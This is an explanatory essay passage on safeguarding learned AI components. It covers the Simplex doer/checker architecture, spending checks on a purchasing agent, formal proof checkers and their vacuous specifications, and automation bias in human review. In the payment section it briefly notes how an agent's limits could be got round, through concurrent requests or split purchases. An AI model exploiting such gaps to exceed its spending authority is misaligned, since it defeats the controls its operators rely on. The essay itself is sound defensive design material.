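In Yang's experiment, fixed rules added almost a full independent layer to a language-model judge, whereas a second judge added only about a third of one. Control engineers use a similar combination when they need a complex component they cannot verify. That component does the work, and a much simpler one limits what it can do.

### The Simplex architecture

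Engineers often call this design "doer and checker". Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and has three parts:

- The complex controller normally runs the system. It may perform very well, but nobody has proved that it is safe.
- The safety controller can do much less, such as braking a car to a stop, but engineers have verified that it works.
- The decision module checks each command from the complex controller before it takes effect. If the command could lead to a state from which the safety controller could not recover, the module puts the safety controller in charge.

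*S3A* (2012) adapts the Simplex architecture to protect against malware and describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller takes back control from the simple one once the system is safe and stable.

Only the safety controller and the decision module need certification in advance, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). Hobbs, Mote and colleagues write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers need not repeat the certification when they change the complex controller. That would suit AI developers, who replace their models every few months.

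Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the complex controller in this case, and the automatic system worked without any information about why the pilot was diving.

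### One cycle in a car

Take the earlier example of a car that is travelling at 20 metres per second toward a wall, can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, and has no room to steer. Its controller runs ten times a second. One cycle might go like this:

1. The sensors report that the wall is 42 metres away.
2. The complex controller requests an acceleration of 2 metres per second every second.
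3. The decision module predicts the result. A tenth of a second later, the car would be moving at 20.2 metres per second with 40.0 metres left, and it would need 20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.8 metres to stop.
4. The module rejects the command and the safety controller brakes. The car stops 2 metres from the wall.

At 45 metres, the same command would have passed, because the car would still have had 43.0 metres to stop. The calculation uses only the speed, the distance, the requested acceleration and the strength of the brakes, so it is just as simple when a huge neural network drives the car.

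The protection still depends on the numbers being right. On a wet road, where the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, the car would hit the wall at 8 metres per second if it began braking 42 metres away. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model of the system becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from that model. Engineers can assume the weakest plausible braking, but the car will then slow down earlier than it usually needs to.

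A checker can also fail if a learned model gives it wrong information. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perception system that leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene. Every later calculation may be correct for that description, and the car may still hit the pedestrian. A distance sensor that feeds the decision module directly would make the module less dependent on the learned model.

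The safety controller and decision module also have to run in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if they share an operating system with the complex controller, a crash can stop all three. *S3A* describes a version that avoids this common-cause failure by putting the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip.

The safety controller can be complex, as long as the check on it is trustworthy. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification of the controller with checks while the system runs. They proved that neural networks could then keep groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

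### One cycle in a software agent

Zheng and colleagues describe Simplex as separating capability from authority. The learned component proposes actions, but whether it may carry them out depends on the checker. The permission systems for agents described earlier follow the same principle. For an agent that buys office supplies and may spend $500 a day, one cycle could look like this:

1. The agent asks a payment service to send a supplier $120.
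2. The service looks up the agent's spending so far that day, which is $410.
3. The payment would bring the total to $530, so the service refuses it.
4. The money stays in the account, and the request goes to an employee.

The safety controller has little to do here because not paying is usually a safe state. But even this check is easy to get wrong. If two copies of the agent each request $80 at the same moment, the service might read the total spent as $410 for both and approve both, taking the total over the limit to $570. The service therefore has to check and record each payment as one indivisible step. A limit on single payments would be weaker still, since an agent could split a large purchase into small ones.

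More general agents need checks on more kinds of action. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes an inner layer that checks every program an agent writes before the program runs. The layer also compares each tool with a digital fingerprint taken at registration, so that an attacker cannot alter the tool unnoticed.

*Tracekit Box* (2026) runs agents inside small virtual machines and keeps a signed record of each decision to let something out. The signatures show that nobody changed a record after signing it, but not that the record was true when it was signed, which depends on who had access to the signing key.

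### A short, complete statement of what is unsafe

The car and the payment service are easy to check because someone can write down exactly what is unsafe. That description has to be short enough for people to inspect the program that enforces it, and complete, because the checker allows anything the description leaves out.

| Task | What is unsafe | What a simple program can check |
|---|---|---|
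| Driving | Exceeding the speed limit | All of it, if the program has the correct speed and limit |
| Paying suppliers | Spending more than $500 a day | All of it, if every payment goes through the program |
| Giving investment advice | Misleading the client | Fragments, such as whether the advice states the fees |
| Doing research | Drawing a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | Fragments, such as whether the arithmetic is right |

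An adviser model might truthfully tell a client that a fund has grown by 9% a year and list all its fees, but not mention that the client can't withdraw the money for ten years. Whether this is misleading depends on when the client will need the money. A company could add a rule that advice must state the withdrawal terms, but a different omission might mislead another client.

Research has the same difficulty, because subtle mistakes are mostly ones that nobody anticipated. A program can rerun the analysis of a drug trial and confirm every number, but it will not detect that the patients who took the drug were younger than the others unless someone thought to have it compare ages.

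Much of ordinary software falls between these extremes. A program can easily detect a crash, but an online shop that accepts the same discount code twice keeps running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that bugs like this, which break implicit rules for how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested ways of finding them with language models, which are themselves learned checkers.

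Even physical safety can be hard to specify. Zheng and colleagues point out that "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone decides what it requires in different conditions. They call the general problem the "specification bottleneck".

Even when nobody can specify a danger, a designer may be able to limit its consequences. For example, a company could prevent its adviser model from making trades, so that bad advice does no harm unless somebody follows it. This restriction does not improve the advice, though, and checking the advice still requires a learned model or a person.

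### Safety standards and the AI Act

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software. Its 2010 edition has four levels of safety integrity, and at the three highest it lists AI-based fault correction as "not recommended". A Simplex design can follow this advice by keeping the learned model out of the safety function. Many industry-specific standards also give little guidance on learned models because, as the Carnegie Mellon chapter *Safety* notes, most of them predate the broad adoption of machine learning.

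ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes AI technology that existing safety standards can cover from technology that needs additional measures, and from technology for which no known measures are enough. It suggests, among other measures, a supervising function that keeps the system within safe limits and a mechanism for switching to a backup. The report only gives guidance, but its committee has since worked on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to set requirements.

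Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in machinery. Under Article 15, providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

This wording permits redundancy but does not require it, nor does it require a backup to fail independently of the main system. It does not rule out using a second copy of the same model, although a copy that fails on the same inputs would do little to meet the article's general requirement.

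The original Act applied Article 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Formal proof as a checker

A formal proof can show that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input, not just the tested ones. Finding a proof is difficult, but a small program called a proof checker can verify each step mechanically. A language model can therefore write the proof, with the checker as a safeguard. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if the model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again.

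Proof checking works even where a mistake could crash a whole computer. *Keel* (2026) puts a verified proof checker in the core of an operating system, which runs small programs supplied by users. When the system's usual analysis cannot establish that a program is safe, the user can supply a proof for the checker to verify.

In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported a much larger use of proofs (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). They started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. For 239 of these test programs, from 123 open-source libraries, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The Rocq proof checker verified the results. The work took a few weeks, whereas earlier projects of this kind took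 experts years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs. They assume a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors. Most phones and servers use other processors. The proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use, and they do not show that a library's answers are right, so an image decoder could return the wrong picture every time without crashing.

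Google DeepMind proved properties much closer to what users want. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported AI-written proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of the proved properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.

A proof checker verifies the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, so nobody has to read them. But people have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify the security properties and describe how the processor works. That is 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but still 650 pages at 40 lines a page.

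### A wrong specification passes every proof

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of what can go wrong in those trusted lines. A program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A proof checker therefore accepts a program that always returns 0, even for the list 5, 3, 7, where the correct answer is 7.

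Vempaty and colleagues also repeated an earlier method in which a language model writes code together with material for a verifier. On one set of programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish running.

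Their own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs in one set and 14.8% in another failed tests that the system had not been given. A likely cause is a specification that doesn't match the task, though some of the failures may have other causes, such as faulty tests.

Specifications can also be wrong about the inputs. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model wrote a condition that excluded some valid inputs, so a proof based on it would have established nothing about those cases. A condition that no input can meet is worse, because it makes any claim provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to formalise the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model wrote that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement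 became provable.

If the proof is about a description of the program instead of the program itself, that description can be wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which language models described real software in a formal language. The descriptions were almost always grammatically valid but scored only about 46% for matching the code.

Shared mistakes therefore become a problem again when one model writes the code, the specification and the proof. The proof checker is still independent, but it checks only the proof, not whether the specification is right. A second language model can't reliably check the specification either. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language-model judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

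Developers can test a specification before relying on it by trying it on answers they know to be wrong. In the first example, the specification would accept 0 as a result for 5, 3, 7, which shows that it is too weak. Such tests expose only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for, so a person who knows what the program is for should also read the specification.

### People as the independent layer

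Ghanem argues that people must keep authority over specifications, because a system's owner is entitled to decide what it should do. People also have to judge many individual actions for which nobody can write a short specification.

There is some reason to expect people and models to make different mistakes, since they learn in different ways and from different experience. Ghanem cites research on images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The alterations measurably affected people only when they had very little time to look, and even then much less than they affected the classifiers.

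But people lose this independence if they rely on the machine's verdict, a tendency called automation bias. For example, if an automated judge approves 10% of dangerous actions, and a reviewer who hasn't seen its verdicts would catch 80% of those, together they let through 2% of dangerous actions. If the reviewer sees the judge's approval first and accepts it unexamined three times out of four, the reviewer catches only 20% of the judge's mistakes, and 8% of dangerous actions get through.

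Ghanem cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that experts as well as novices stop checking a system that is usually right, and that this is hard to correct with training or instruction. The AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be enabled to stay aware of automation bias. The evidence suggests that awareness alone will not be enough, so companies also have to change how reviews work.

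Ghanem suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. He cites a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar designs reduced over-reliance on the machine. Recording a judgement first takes time, because reviewers have to examine every case properly. At two minutes each, the 680 permission requests a day in the earlier example would take almost 23 hours, which is full-time work for about three reviewers.

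Reviewers also need to see failures often enough to expect them. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer checks 100 a day, they will see a dangerous one about every two working weeks, and approving everything would be right 99.9% of the time. Ghanem recommends planting known bad cases among the real ones, as in the exercises described earlier. Parasuraman and Manzey's results support this, because people became vigilant again when the automation's reliability varied.

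Reviewers should also regularly do some of the work without the machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed four decades ago that the more reliable automation becomes, the less practice people have had when they need to take over.

Some decisions must be made before anyone could review them, such as disconnecting a computer that is leaking data. For these, Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define in advance an "action envelope", a set of actions the agent may take immediately because the organisation can reverse them soon enough to avoid serious harm. Staff check those actions afterward. The envelope could include disconnecting the computer, because someone can reconnect it. Erasing the computer's disk would fall outside the envelope, so the agent would need approval first, even if there were no time to wait for it.
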